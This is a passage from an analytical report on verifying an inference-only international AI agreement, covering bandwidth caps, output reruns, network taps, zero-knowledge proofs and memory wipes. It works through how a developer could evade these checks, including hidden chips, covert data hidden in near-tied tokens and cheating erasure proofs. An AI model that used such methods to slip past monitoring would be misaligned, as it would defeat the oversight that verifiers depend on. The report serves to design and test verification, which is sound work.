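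On a general knowledge test, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, both trained in ordinary data centres. It did worse than both on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it doesn't show that the method preserves performance.

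The reported 70 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same paper. Each update should be about 2 gigabytes after compression. At the stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second, sending it would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others at the stated 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes (own arithmetic). Either the participants had faster connections or they sent less data than the compression ratio implies. The 94.5% figure may therefore not hold under a strict cap.

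Other recent runs provide weaker evidence for this purpose:

- Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, a company's account of its own system, reports splitting a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages on separate machines, with three replicas. It ran at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre. But it stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, so it tested the system and did not produce a finished model. Its typical upload speed was about ten times the looser cap.
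- Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 25 times the looser cap.
- Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, reports a model with 7.5 billion weights trained on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards.
- 0G, another company, claims a 357-fold saving in communication for a model with 107 billion weights.

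These internet training runs used far less computation than frontier models. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier internet runs were in the same range, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models of 2025.

### From 72 billion weights to a trillion

Applying Covenant-72B's savings to a model with a trillion weights gives a first estimate of how much the looser cap would slow training. A full update at four bytes per weight is 4 terabytes, and compressing it 146-fold leaves about 27 gigabytes, which a rack can send in about 46 minutes at 10 MB/s. If each step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps between merges take five minutes. The rack therefore spends about 51 minutes on five minutes of training, a roughly tenfold slowdown (own arithmetic). At 100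 KB/s, sending the same update takes 76 hours, and the slowdown is about 900-fold.

Slowing the declared chips tenfold is too weak if the developer has hidden 5% of its chips, because the declared chips would still contribute nearly twice as much as the hidden ones. The two groups would contribute equally at a 19-fold slowdown, and a 900-fold slowdown would make the declared chips almost irrelevant.

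The estimate is sensitive to several assumptions, which do not all err in the same direction:

- **Length of a step.** Covenant-72B's steps took about 40 seconds. With steps that long, the slowdown at 10 MB/s would be just over threefold.
- **Incoming updates.** In Covenant-72B, every participant downloads everyone else's updates. With 1,000 racks, each would have to receive about 27 terabytes per round, which takes a month at 10 MB/s. A developer would have to combine the updates somewhere first, and the combination of many sparse updates is much less sparse than any one of them.
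- **Number of replicas.** A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 1,000 racks, and a cap on each rack would push the developer towards one replica per rack. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, 1,000 replicas need nearly four times as much computation as ordinary training. If that penalty multiplies the first one, tenfold becomes about fortyfold.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) presents a model that is less favourable to the verifier. It estimates that training over connections of 100 megabits per second, slightly faster than the looser cap, costs about three times as much as centralised training. Most of the extra cost arises because the replicas diverge.

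### Reinforcement learning across declared and hidden machines

The estimates so far concern pre-training, in which every chip has to contribute to the gradients. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrain because most of its computation is inference. A developer under an inference-only agreement would also have good reason to choose reinforcement learning, since the developer already has capable models to improve. Declared machines could generate rollouts while hidden machines, with no cap on the connections between them, compute the weight updates. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that rollouts are easier to spread over many sites than pre-training is.

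This is the case in which hidden and declared chips are worth more together than apart. Suppose that for each unit of computation spent on changing the weights, a training run can use r units of rollouts. A developer that hides a share h of its chips can then put this much of its fleet to work:

usable share = h × (1 + r), up to a maximum of 100%

According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a training run for a model with 32 billion weights, and the machines producing rollouts had four times the computing power of those doing the training. At that ratio, a developer that trained on a hidden 5% of its chips and produced rollouts on the others could use 25% of its fleet, and at a ratio of 19 it could use all of it (own arithmetic). If it had hidden only 0.1%, it could use just 2% even at a ratio of 19, so finding hidden chips helps against this arrangement too.

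Clymer thinks a ratio near 19 is realistic. A model learns very little from most rollouts, so the hidden machines could train on only the most informative 5%. But in one experiment he cites, results began to worsen once training used only a sixteenth of the rollouts (about 6%).

The two sets of machines still have to communicate. Rollouts are text, so they fit under either cap. The declared machines also need the updated model, which is much larger and would take the 28 hours or 116 days in the table above to send, unless the developer can make the updates much smaller. Some delay is acceptable because, as Epoch AI notes, developers often use rollouts from a model two to five steps out of date. If the agreement includes checks on outputs, the developer would also have to hide the rollouts from those checks, perhaps in the random variation between original and recomputed answers.

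Clymer concludes that these obstacles can probably be overcome and that inference checks like those then in prototype would hardly slow training. He doesn't think caps are sufficient without at least one much stricter measure, such as frequent memory wipes or near-complete accounting of the computation.

The main reason to doubt this conclusion is that the evidence comes from small systems. INTELLECT-2's model had 32 billion weights, and nobody has published a frontier-scale run that divides the work this way under a cap of 10 MB/s, let alone 100 KB/s. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear how far low-communication methods can keep up with conventional training at the frontier. Different methods of reducing communication may also interfere with each other. Cruz, for example, left out compressed weight updates because his team had not studied how they would interact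 with its other compression.

But the lack of large tests doesn't show that the methods would fail. Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to limit the scale of training over the internet soon, and thinks frontier companies haven't used it because they can afford something better. An agreement that took away their fast cables would remove that option. It seems reasonable to expect the caps to work better against pre-training than against reinforcement learning, where the developer needs fewer new results.

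### Video and other legitimate traffic

A cap that suits text would block some services that an inference-only agreement is meant to allow. A high-definition video stream takes very roughly 5 megabits per second, or 0.6 MB/s. A single stream would need six times the tighter cap, and the looser cap would allow about 16 streams per rack, or one for every six chips.

A service that generates video needs a high limit on outgoing data, which would also let a rack send gradients. An assistant that watches a computer screen, or a model that controls a robot, needs a high limit on incoming data, which a developer could also use to deliver an updated model for reinforcement learning. Setting separate limits for each direction would help when a service needs a high limit in only one. Reserving certain racks for video would confine the problem to those racks, but they would then be the obvious place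 to cheat. No published proposal establishes how much of this traffic an agreement could allow.

The cap would also burden text services. Some systems move a conversation's stored state between racks, and developers would have to rewrite them to keep it in one rack. The group of chips inside the cap must also be large enough to run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which at its usual precision doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s. A whole rack has enough memory for that model. If models outgrow the rack, the verifier will have to allow larger groups, which can train larger models on their own.

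### How far published methods fall short

The baseline for comparing each cap with published methods is ordinary training of a trillion-weight model in ten-second steps. Sending a full 4-terabyte update at each step requires 400 GB/s, the speed of the cables that the agreement would remove. An evader has to reduce that rate to the cap. Covenant-72B merged every 30 steps and used 146-fold compression, which together reduce the rate by a factor of about 4,400. If merging every 300 steps worked equally well with the same compression, the factor would be about 44,000.

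| | 10 MB/s | 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in traffic needed | 40,000-fold | 4,000,000-fold |
| Still missing with Covenant-72B's savings | 9-fold | 900-fold |
| Still missing if merging every 300 steps works | nothing | 90-fold |
| Training time needed between merges | 46 minutes | 76 hours |

*Own arithmetic, for outgoing updates of a trillion-weight model compressed 146-fold.*

Training under the 10 MB/s cap would therefore mostly require extending existing methods. Charles and colleagues have already tested merging every 300 steps and found that larger models tolerate long intervals better, though their models were small and they did not compress the updates. A developer would still have to make the savings work together across about fifty times as many replicas as Covenant-72B had, and find a way to combine the incoming updates. Training would be about four times slower than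 normal if the developer managed this at the penalty that Epoch AI's trend implies, and about forty times slower if it could do no better than Covenant-72B's savings. A hidden 5% of chips would matter as much as the declared chips at a slowdown of 19 times, which lies between these two estimates.

Under the 100 KB/s cap, a developer would have to find a further 90-fold reduction in data or a way to keep replicas useful after three days of training alone. The specialist models that Clymer cites trained for about that long before merging, but they were learning separate subjects. In reinforcement learning, only the updated model has to reach the declared racks. If a developer could compress that model a hundredfold, delivery would take about 17 minutes at 10 MB/s and 28 hours at 100 KB/s (own arithmetic). Seventeen minutes is close to the few minutes that Clymer gives as the usual interval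 between updates, but a 28-hour delay would require training to tolerate much older rollouts.

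## Recomputing a sample of outputs

Rollouts for a forbidden model fit under a bandwidth cap as easily as answers to customers. Output recomputation is meant to distinguish them by rerunning a sample of recorded requests on the declared model.

How well recomputing outputs works depends on how closely a rerun has to match the original. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer estimates that a developer could hide data in about 1% of its output and still pass the prototypes he knew of. He thinks that figure has to fall below 0.01% before the check would stop reinforcement learning. How long the measure holds therefore depends on whether verifiers can reduce the figure that far, and on whether 0.01% is the right target.

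### From the cable to the rerun

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* follows a single request through the whole procedure:

1. A network tap on the cable copies everything that enters and leaves a group of servers. It doesn't try to separate requests from other traffic.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters the data. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
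3. The developer keeps the full record and a list of which hashes belong to which request. It also recomputes the hashes, to confirm that the tap sent the verifier nothing else.
4. At any later date, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the data behind them.
5. Separate machines inside the developer's facility check the data against the hashes, rerun the request and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
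6. If everything matches, the machines release only a confirmation.

The developer commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't prepare a clean sample. Because the verifier can also recheck old records with better software, a cheating developer has to guess what future checks will detect.

Neither side will trust a tap that relies on a chip the other has made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using passive splitters, which are fused strands of glass that send the same light to two places, so that each side can see exactly what the other's device emits. To prevent anyone from hiding messages in the traffic, the proposed gateway overwrites the free fields in each packet's header with random numbers that both parties helped to generate, and it releases packets on a fixed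 schedule so that their timing carries no information. Nobody has yet built the gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, though similar devices already run at that speed.

### How many records to rerun

Suppose that the developer has falsified m records and that the verifier reruns each record with probability p. The chance of catching at least one false record is

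chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If the verifier reruns one record in a thousand and 3,000 records are false, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. If it reruns one in a million, the chance falls to 0.3%.

A verifier may care more about the share of records that are false than about their number. With n reruns and a false share f, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* calculates that 3,200 reruns would expose a developer that falsifies 0.1% of its records with 96% probability. At a false share of 0.01%, the same probability would require 32,000 reruns. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token and each request is 6,000 tokens long, 32,000 reruns a day would occupy about 270 server processors, including a tenfold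 allowance for imitating the AI chips' rounding in software (own arithmetic from that paper's figures). That would be a small addition to a data centre with 200,000 AI chips.

A data centre of that size might handle 17 billion requests a day, according to Cankaya's system overview. If the verifier reran 32,000 of them a day, the developer could falsify about 27,000 answers over the whole agreement before its risk of being caught passed 5% (own arithmetic). This estimate assumes that rerunning a false record always exposes it, which is not true if the verifier has to tolerate small differences.

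### Why honest reruns differ

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if every result is rounded to two significant figures, adding 100 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 108, which rounds to 110. On an AI chip, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together.

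These differences are usually tiny, but they can decide which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model set to always pick the most likely token gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

A verifier that cannot reproduce the rounding has to accept either token in a near-tie. The developer can then choose between the tokens to encode information. The answer still reads normally and passes the rerun. The table shows how much data this could carry under the tighter bandwidth cap of 100 KB/s per rack, assuming rollouts of 10,000 tokens at two bytes each.

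| Share of output that can carry hidden data | Hidden data per rack | Rollouts per rack per day (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 KB/s | 4,300 |
| 0.5% | 500 bytes/s | 2,200 |
| 0.01% | 10 bytes/s | 43 |

This channel is better for the developer than falsifying whole answers, because using it carries no risk. Even at 0.01%, the 2,000 racks in a 200,000-chip data centre could send out about 86,000 rollouts a day. Falsifying whole answers would send out only about 27,000 before the risk of detection became serious.

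### Current methods and their error

Karvonen and colleagues reduce the tolerance by removing the randomness that models normally use. To choose a token, a model gives every candidate a score and adds some random noise, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If the developer and the verifier start from the same seed, the number that determines the noise, they should nearly always get the same winner. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures any disagreement as

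deviation = total for the verifier's winner − total for the recorded token

The deviation is zero if the tokens match and small if they differ because two candidates were nearly tied. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method adds no traffic, because the tokens themselves are the evidence. The verifier can also feed the whole recorded answer to the model at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

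Token-DiFR detects changes that affect every answer well. It needed only 300 tokens to recognise almost perfectly that a model had been replaced with a more coarsely rounded copy. Rarer changes are more relevant here. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues made the model choose at random among its top candidates for 1% of tokens. With a model of 30 billion weights and a verifier that had to allow for several types of hardware, the standard version of the method could not detect this when the choice was between the top two, but a version that gave more weight to rare, large deviations could. A covert channel that uses 1% of tokens is therefore close to the limit of what these statistics can detect across several types of hardware.

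In TOPLOC, an earlier method, the developer's servers record the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer, and the verifier compares them with the numbers it computes itself. In the hardest test by Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to match the accuracy that their own compressed fingerprints reached with 7.25. Both figures are larger than the token itself, so under a tight cap the fingerprints would have to stay inside the facility. A more serious limitation is that such fingerprints are evidence only that the model processed a text, so a developer could run the model over text written elsewhere and submit valid fingerprints. TOPLOC is useful for checking which model a server is running, but it does not close the covert channel.

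*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same approach as Token-DiFR to measure how much of a stolen model a thief could hide in ordinary answers. For a model with 30 billion weights, at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, less than 0.5% of the output's capacity remained usable for hiding data. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with tests that stay valid however often the verifier checks the results.

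A leak of 0.5% is half of Clymer's estimate for prototypes but 50 times his threshold. Cankaya and colleagues convert it to about 0.1 bits per token and calculate that 200,000 chips working at full speed without a cap could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### Exact reruns

The best result published in 2026 is the exact matching mentioned earlier, which removes the tolerance. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the developer has to record its chip type, software versions, exact weights, the way it divides the model between chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya wrote software that reproduces every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. Its results exactly matched those of four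 chip types for one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model. For attention, the other kind, all 71 million intermediate numbers compared were identical.

The emulator's record of no errors in 71 million can't be compared directly with Clymer's 0.01% threshold. The emulator predicted the internal arithmetic of a small model (4 billion weights) under honest conditions. Clymer's threshold concerns how much a cheating developer could get out of a working data centre, which nobody has measured for exact reruns. Most leading models also have a more complicated design than the one Cankaya emulated. Real chips running such models usually gave identical results in repeated runs. The exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese model, because one of its software components added numbers in an unpredictable order.

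Developers can also use deterministic software, whose results do not depend on the batch size. Cankaya says that one version, released in 2025 by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, reduces speed by about 20%, though others give 5% for the same company. DeepSeek says that it loses very little speed with the software for its V4 model, released in April 2026.

Exact matching works only if the agreement also limits the developer's choices. A developer free to pick the seed or the batch size could influence the output, and the rerun would still match. The parties therefore need to generate the seeds jointly, and either fix the batch size by rule or require software whose outputs don't depend on it.

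Some uses of the servers would pass even a perfect rerun:

- **Incoming data.** Customers can write anything in a prompt, so Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on data hidden there. A developer could send in an updated model this way, as fast as the bandwidth cap allows.
- **Honest answers.** A developer could collect the approved model's own answers and train a hidden model on them. The verifier would have to recognise this from the content of the requests.

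With exact reruns, 0.01% nevertheless looks achievable. Clymer first wrote that it was unclear whether verifiers could get below 1%, but later added that he thought recomputing outputs was probably workable at short notice.

### Who carries out the rerun

A rerun needs the model's weights and the customer's conversation, both of which the developer wants to keep secret. The proposals differ mainly in whose machines receive the weights and conversation.

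The most direct option is to recompute on machines that the verifier trusts, so the verifier knows exactly which program ran. If the agreement has a whitelist, the machines only have to confirm that the program and the weights are on it. They don't have to determine whether an arbitrary program trains a model, which no general method can do for every possible program. To protect the developer, the design in Cankaya's system overview has three small clusters in a sealed room at the developer's site. The developer trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. In each cluster, fast AI chips do the heavy calculation while a much simpler device compares the results. The fast chips never receive the recorded answer, so they can't pass the check by copying it.

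Secrets could still leak slowly. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds (own arithmetic). Even a deliberate fault reveals one bit, because the other side notices that a result is missing, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. A reader thought that sharing weights with an adversary was a lot to ask. Clymer agreed that this was a big drawback and pointed to early work on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it.

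Reruns on the developer's own machines avoid this risk, but the verifier then sees only hashes, the sizes of inputs and outputs, and the amount of computation, not the program itself. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a rule based on these quantities, which they call compartmentalisation. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. It must then be able to reproduce each output from those weights and code, using only a small input and a small amount of computation.

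The limits can be generous for inference and still exclude training. A conversation of a million tokens is about 2 megabytes, while a training run might use a trillion tokens, a million times as many. Dividing the training into small steps wouldn't get it under the limits, because each step needs the weights and other data left by the previous one. For a model the size of Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, those data take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or up to ten million times the size of the conversation.

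Compartmentalisation works less well against rollouts because a rollout, like an answer to a customer, has a small input, a small output and a modest amount of computation. The rule excludes rollouts from a forbidden model only if the committed weights are the approved ones, which is harder to establish when the verifier cannot look at them. The proposal is new, and no independent test has shown how well it works.

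A zero-knowledge proof could in principle satisfy both sides by convincing the verifier that a committed model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. However, these proofs require a lot of computation. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Running the model itself would take about 0.4 seconds, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long (own arithmetic). Cankaya's system overview considers this almost practical because the verifier needs only a sample. Out of 200,000 chips, 100 could produce enough proofs each day to rule out a share of false outputs above 0.028% with 95% confidence. A model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips, if the trend in zkLLM's computing requirements continues.

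However, zkLLM proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which sometimes produces a different token than the real model. In small experiments, tolerating these mismatches left a covert channel of about 0.3 bits per token, three times what remains with DiFR. Proving the chip's exact arithmetic would close the channel, but in tests with very small models, doing so took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

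With a millionfold overhead, a developer that set aside 0.1% of its computing capacity could prove one token in a billion if each token could be proved on its own. At Google's late-2025 volume of 480 trillion tokens a month, that would be 480,000 tokens. But each token depends on the whole conversation before it, so the proof has to cover every earlier token too. With an average of 10,000 tokens of context, each proof takes about 10,000 times as much computation, and the same capacity is enough for only 48 tokens a month. Ruling out a share of false outputs above 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 checks, whereas 48 checks would rule out only shares above 6% (own arithmetic).

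Proving a whole conversation at once would spread this overhead over all its tokens. But chips round slightly differently when they process a finished text than when they generate it token by token, so the check would again have to allow small mismatches. Programming errors in other zero-knowledge systems have also let people prove false statements. For an agreement that has to start within a year, reruns on trusted machines look like the most practical choice, provided the developer accepts some risk to its secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace them if the overhead falls far enough.

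### Signals that bypass the taps

Reruns cover only the traffic that passes through the taps. A developer that owns the building could try to send data through the servers' radio waves, sound, heat or varying power draw instead. Cankaya's system overview describes radio and power lines as the fastest of these channels and recommends shielding, filters and jamming. The goal is to limit hidden signals to less than a few kilobits per second, which is much easier than eliminating them.

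Whether that is good enough depends on whether the limit applies to each rack or to the whole building. If every rack could leak one kilobit (125 bytes) per second, the total would be more than 12 times what Clymer's threshold allows under the tighter cap, but the same leak from an entire building with 1,000 racks would be only about 1% of the allowance (own arithmetic). An analyst should therefore ask for a measurement at both levels. Existing equipment for shielding secret facilities won't help much in the short term, because workers assemble and test much of it by hand and in small numbers.

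The gateway may leave small channels of its own. If the developer could vary the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window, it could send about 19 bits per window, or nearly 2 kilobits per second on one link, so Cankaya and colleagues fix the number. Changing the order of packets from different connections could carry much more, so the gateway needs to impose a standard order. Choosing when to fake hardware failures would convey only about a kilobit a day in total from a cluster of 200,000 chips, which should have about 96 failures a day.

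### Learning from one rollout in 10,000

Clymer bases his threshold on only one experiment, the one mentioned earlier, in which results began to worsen at one rollout in sixteen. A leak of 0.01% would let out one rollout in 10,000, so the threshold is 625 times stricter than the level at which results began to worsen.

This is weak support for such an exact number. The experiment shows where performance starts to fall, but not how quickly it falls after that or when training stops being worthwhile. It also concerns the share of rollouts that training keeps, but a model's learning depends on how many it receives, and a developer with more racks gets more rollouts out at the same percentage.

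We can also compare the leak with what the hidden chips could produce on their own if they spent half their time generating rollouts.

| Share that can leak | Rollouts that get out | Compared with the hidden chips' own, if 5% are hidden | If 0.1% are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 38% as many | 20 times as many |
| 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 19% as many | 10 times as many |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% as many | 20% as many |

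*Own arithmetic.*

If the developer has hidden 5% of its chips, even a 1% leak adds fairly little to the number of rollouts. But the developer would be able to send only the best ones, and nobody has published how much better the best 1% or 0.01% are than the rest. If it has hidden only 0.1% of its chips, a 1% leak would multiply its supply of rollouts, so a target close to 0.01% makes sense based on quantity alone. That target seems cautious for a large hidden share and about right for a small one.

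The estimate is less conservative if the developer compresses the rollouts. Text contains only a few bits of information per token, so compression would probably let the developer fit about five times as many rollouts into the same channel, or one in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. That is 125 times beyond the published result instead of 625.

Several advances could make the threshold too loose. Researchers might learn to identify the very few rollouts that teach a model the most. Or the declared machines might reduce each rollout to a short lesson before sending it, which Clymer compares to a person who trips on a shoelace and remembers only to tie it next time. Sending a 200-byte lesson instead of a 20-kilobyte rollout would cut the data sent by a factor of 100, which is nearly all of the remaining gap. Clymer also mentions methods that improve a model by trying out variations instead of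 computing gradients, which might require sending little more than scores.

Any of these could come from someone who isn't trying to evade an agreement. Ordinary developers also want to learn more from fewer rollouts, because rollouts are expensive, and they often publish what they find.

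## Wiping server memory

Reruns limit only what a developer can get out of a rack unnoticed, so the developer can still send in an updated model hidden in customers' prompts and use the rack to produce rollouts with it. Wiping the rack's memory destroys the updated model, so the developer has to send it again.

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer argues that wiping servers every few minutes would make training impractical with current algorithms. But *Memory Wipes*, a report by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on AI verification, estimates that one wipe of a modern AI server takes about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the server contains disks. Whether such slow wipes would still make training impractical depends on how small a useful model update can be.

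### Filling memory with data that is slow to recreate

Computer scientists call a test that a machine has overwritten its memory a proof of secure erasure. Amodo Design uses a version from Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, who designed it to clear malware from cheap internet-connected devices. It has three phases:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its memory.
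2. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of that data, one at a time, and measures how long each answer takes.
3. The verifier accepts the wipe only if every block is correct and every answer arrived within the time limit.

Because the seed is short, a cheating machine could throw a block away and recalculate it when asked. To prevent this, the method makes each block depend on earlier ones:

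block n = H(n, the earlier blocks linked to n)

H is a hash function, like the one that fingerprints network traffic. To recreate a missing block, the machine must first recreate the blocks that lead to it. The method is secure if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the machine can calculate within the time limit and γ is the smallest number it would need to recreate a missing block.

Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes per second on a server processor and assumed a time limit of one millisecond, so q is about 40,900. It set γ at 65,536, which is only 1.6 times q (own arithmetic). A developer could therefore cheat with a secretly modified machine that calculated hashes 60% faster. The verifier could raise γ, but the wipe would then take longer.

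The machine could also fetch a missing block from a neighbour. Bursuc and colleagues assume that outside helpers are slow to reach, which may be true of a household device but not of a server in a data centre. According to Cankaya's system overview, reading from a machine's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, and reading from another server's memory over a fast network takes one to two microseconds. A one-millisecond limit is at least 500 times longer than that network read.

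A bandwidth cap does not solve this problem, because a block is only 32 bytes and the machine would need very few. The verifier has to disconnect the rack from everything else during the queries or time the answers to within a microsecond. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's, so disconnection looks like the safer choice. All the machines in the rack must also be full at the same time, or the developer could move data from one to another.

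### How many blocks to query

As with reruns, n random queries detect a missing share f with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Clymer wants the verifier to be able to rule out a hidden model of 1 gigabyte. In his example, a rack has 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so 1 gigabyte is about 0.005% of the total. Detecting a missing share that small with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 queries (own arithmetic). At one millisecond per query, that adds about a minute to the wipe.

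The verifier needs the correct answers but doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. Amodo Design divides the memory into chunks that the machine fills independently of each other, and the verifier recalculates only the chunks it will query. With chunks of about 2 megabytes, 60,000 queries would involve fewer than 1% of the chunks (own arithmetic).

When wipes are frequent, each one needs fewer queries. With 6,000 queries per wipe, the chance of detecting the hidden gigabyte is only 26% in a single wipe but reaches 95% after ten, which is too high for a developer that wants to stay undetected.

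Smaller hidden files are much harder to detect. Finding a gap of 5 megabytes with the same confidence would take about 11.5 million queries. Running them one at a time would take more than three hours, but querying 100 chips at once would cut this to about two minutes.

The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes an alternative to sampling, in which each answer depends on the entire contents of memory. The note points out that a machine could keep some of the data on a disk and fetch it as needed. It considers disks too slow for this to work, which is true only for large amounts of data. By the note's figures, a chip can read all 100 gigabytes of its memory in about 0.03 seconds, and a disk could supply about 300 megabytes in that time (own arithmetic). The note warns that it probably contains major errors, and nobody has tested the method on a real AI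 chip.

### What a rack can gain between wipes

Wipes are much more effective in combination with data-flow limits. After each wipe, the rack has only the approved model, and everything else has to come in through the capped connection:

largest amount of new data received = connection speed × time between wipes

Over a 100 KB/s connection, a rack can receive 6 megabytes between wipes if its memory is wiped every minute, or 8.6 gigabytes if it is wiped once a day. At 10 MB/s, those amounts rise to 600 megabytes and 864 gigabytes. The rack can also train locally between wipes, but it has to send the results out through the same connection before the next wipe or lose them.

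Clymer considers a developer that divides a 100-gigabyte model into parts of about 3 gigabytes and sends one to each rack. At 100 KB/s, a part takes more than eight hours to arrive. If the verifier wipes the rack before then, the part never arrives in full.

Wiping memory fully prevents a rack from using an update only if the interval between wipes is no longer than the update's delivery time. A 5-megabyte update takes 50 seconds to arrive at 100 KB/s, so a wipe every 50 seconds leaves the rack no time to use it. With a wipe every minute, the rack can use it for 10 seconds in each minute, and with a wipe every ten minutes, for more than 90% of the time (own arithmetic). The verifier therefore has to keep the interval close to the delivery time of the smallest useful update. A new method that shrinks updates tenfold could make an effective schedule nearly useless.

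More frequent wipes cost the developer more, because the rack can't serve customers during a wipe. If the parties accept 10% downtime, the interval between wipes has to be nine times as long as the wipe. The table shows how fast a wipe would have to be to prevent delivery of updates of different sizes.

| Smallest useful update | Delivery at 100 KB/s | Longest acceptable wipe | Delivery at 10 MB/s | Longest acceptable wipe |
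|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GB | 8.3 hours | 56 minutes | 5 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 100 MB | 17 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 10 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 5 MB | 50 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

*Own arithmetic, allowing 10% downtime.*

A 43-minute wipe is therefore fast enough to stop 3-gigabyte parts under the tighter cap. Under the looser cap, stopping even those parts would require a wipe about 80 times faster, lasting about half a minute. Wiping every five minutes with 10% downtime would require a wipe of about the same length.

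These figures cover only the wipe itself. Each wipe also clears the stored state of customers' conversations, which the rack then has to recalculate from the text. That would take a lot of computation for a service with long conversations if wipes came every few minutes.

### Amodo Design's tests

Amodo Design began with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The team built a minimal operating system and overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the machine's 2 gigabytes of memory, as well as an attached disk. It then tested the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips.

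Most of the work in filling memory goes into blocks that the machine doesn't keep. These blocks are too easy to recreate, so the machine calculates them only to reach harder ones and then overwrites them. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single structure would have taken about 61 hours, because the server would have had to calculate more than 2,000 hashes for every block it kept. Dividing the memory into chunks and filling many at once made this much faster. The company used different hash functions for the AI chips and the main processors so that neither could easily help the other cheat.

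Amodo Design extrapolated the 43-minute figure by scaling its H200 results up to the memory of one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system that fills a whole rack. A rack could take about the same time if all its trays worked in parallel, but nobody has reported a complete wipe of a GB200 rack. The company corrected an earlier version of its results, which had left out part of the security requirement. Cankaya also estimates tens of minutes for memory and hours for disks, but he cites Amodo Design's experiments, so his estimate isn't independent evidence.

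The 24-hour figure comes from a test of one disk. The disk could supposedly write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes, presumably because it had used up its fast cache. It averaged 160 mebibytes per second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill 1 terabyte. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space would take 15 times as long, or about 24 hours, assuming it fills its disks one after another and they are no faster than the one tested.

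### Memory that stays unwiped

The wiping program takes up some memory itself, so it can't overwrite everything. On the Raspberry Pi, up to 5% of the memory remained unwiped. Amodo Design expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped on larger systems by using a minimal operating system, but it still has to reduce the space that the AI chips' drivers take up. Network switches also have memory, and the company hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

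Disks are a bigger problem. Flash drives contain spare capacity that the rest of the computer normally can't address, but a developer that reprogrammed its drives might be able to use it. By one reading of Amodo Design's estimates, a 24-hour wipe could leave about 110 terabytes of this space unwiped across a rack, enough for many copies of a large model.

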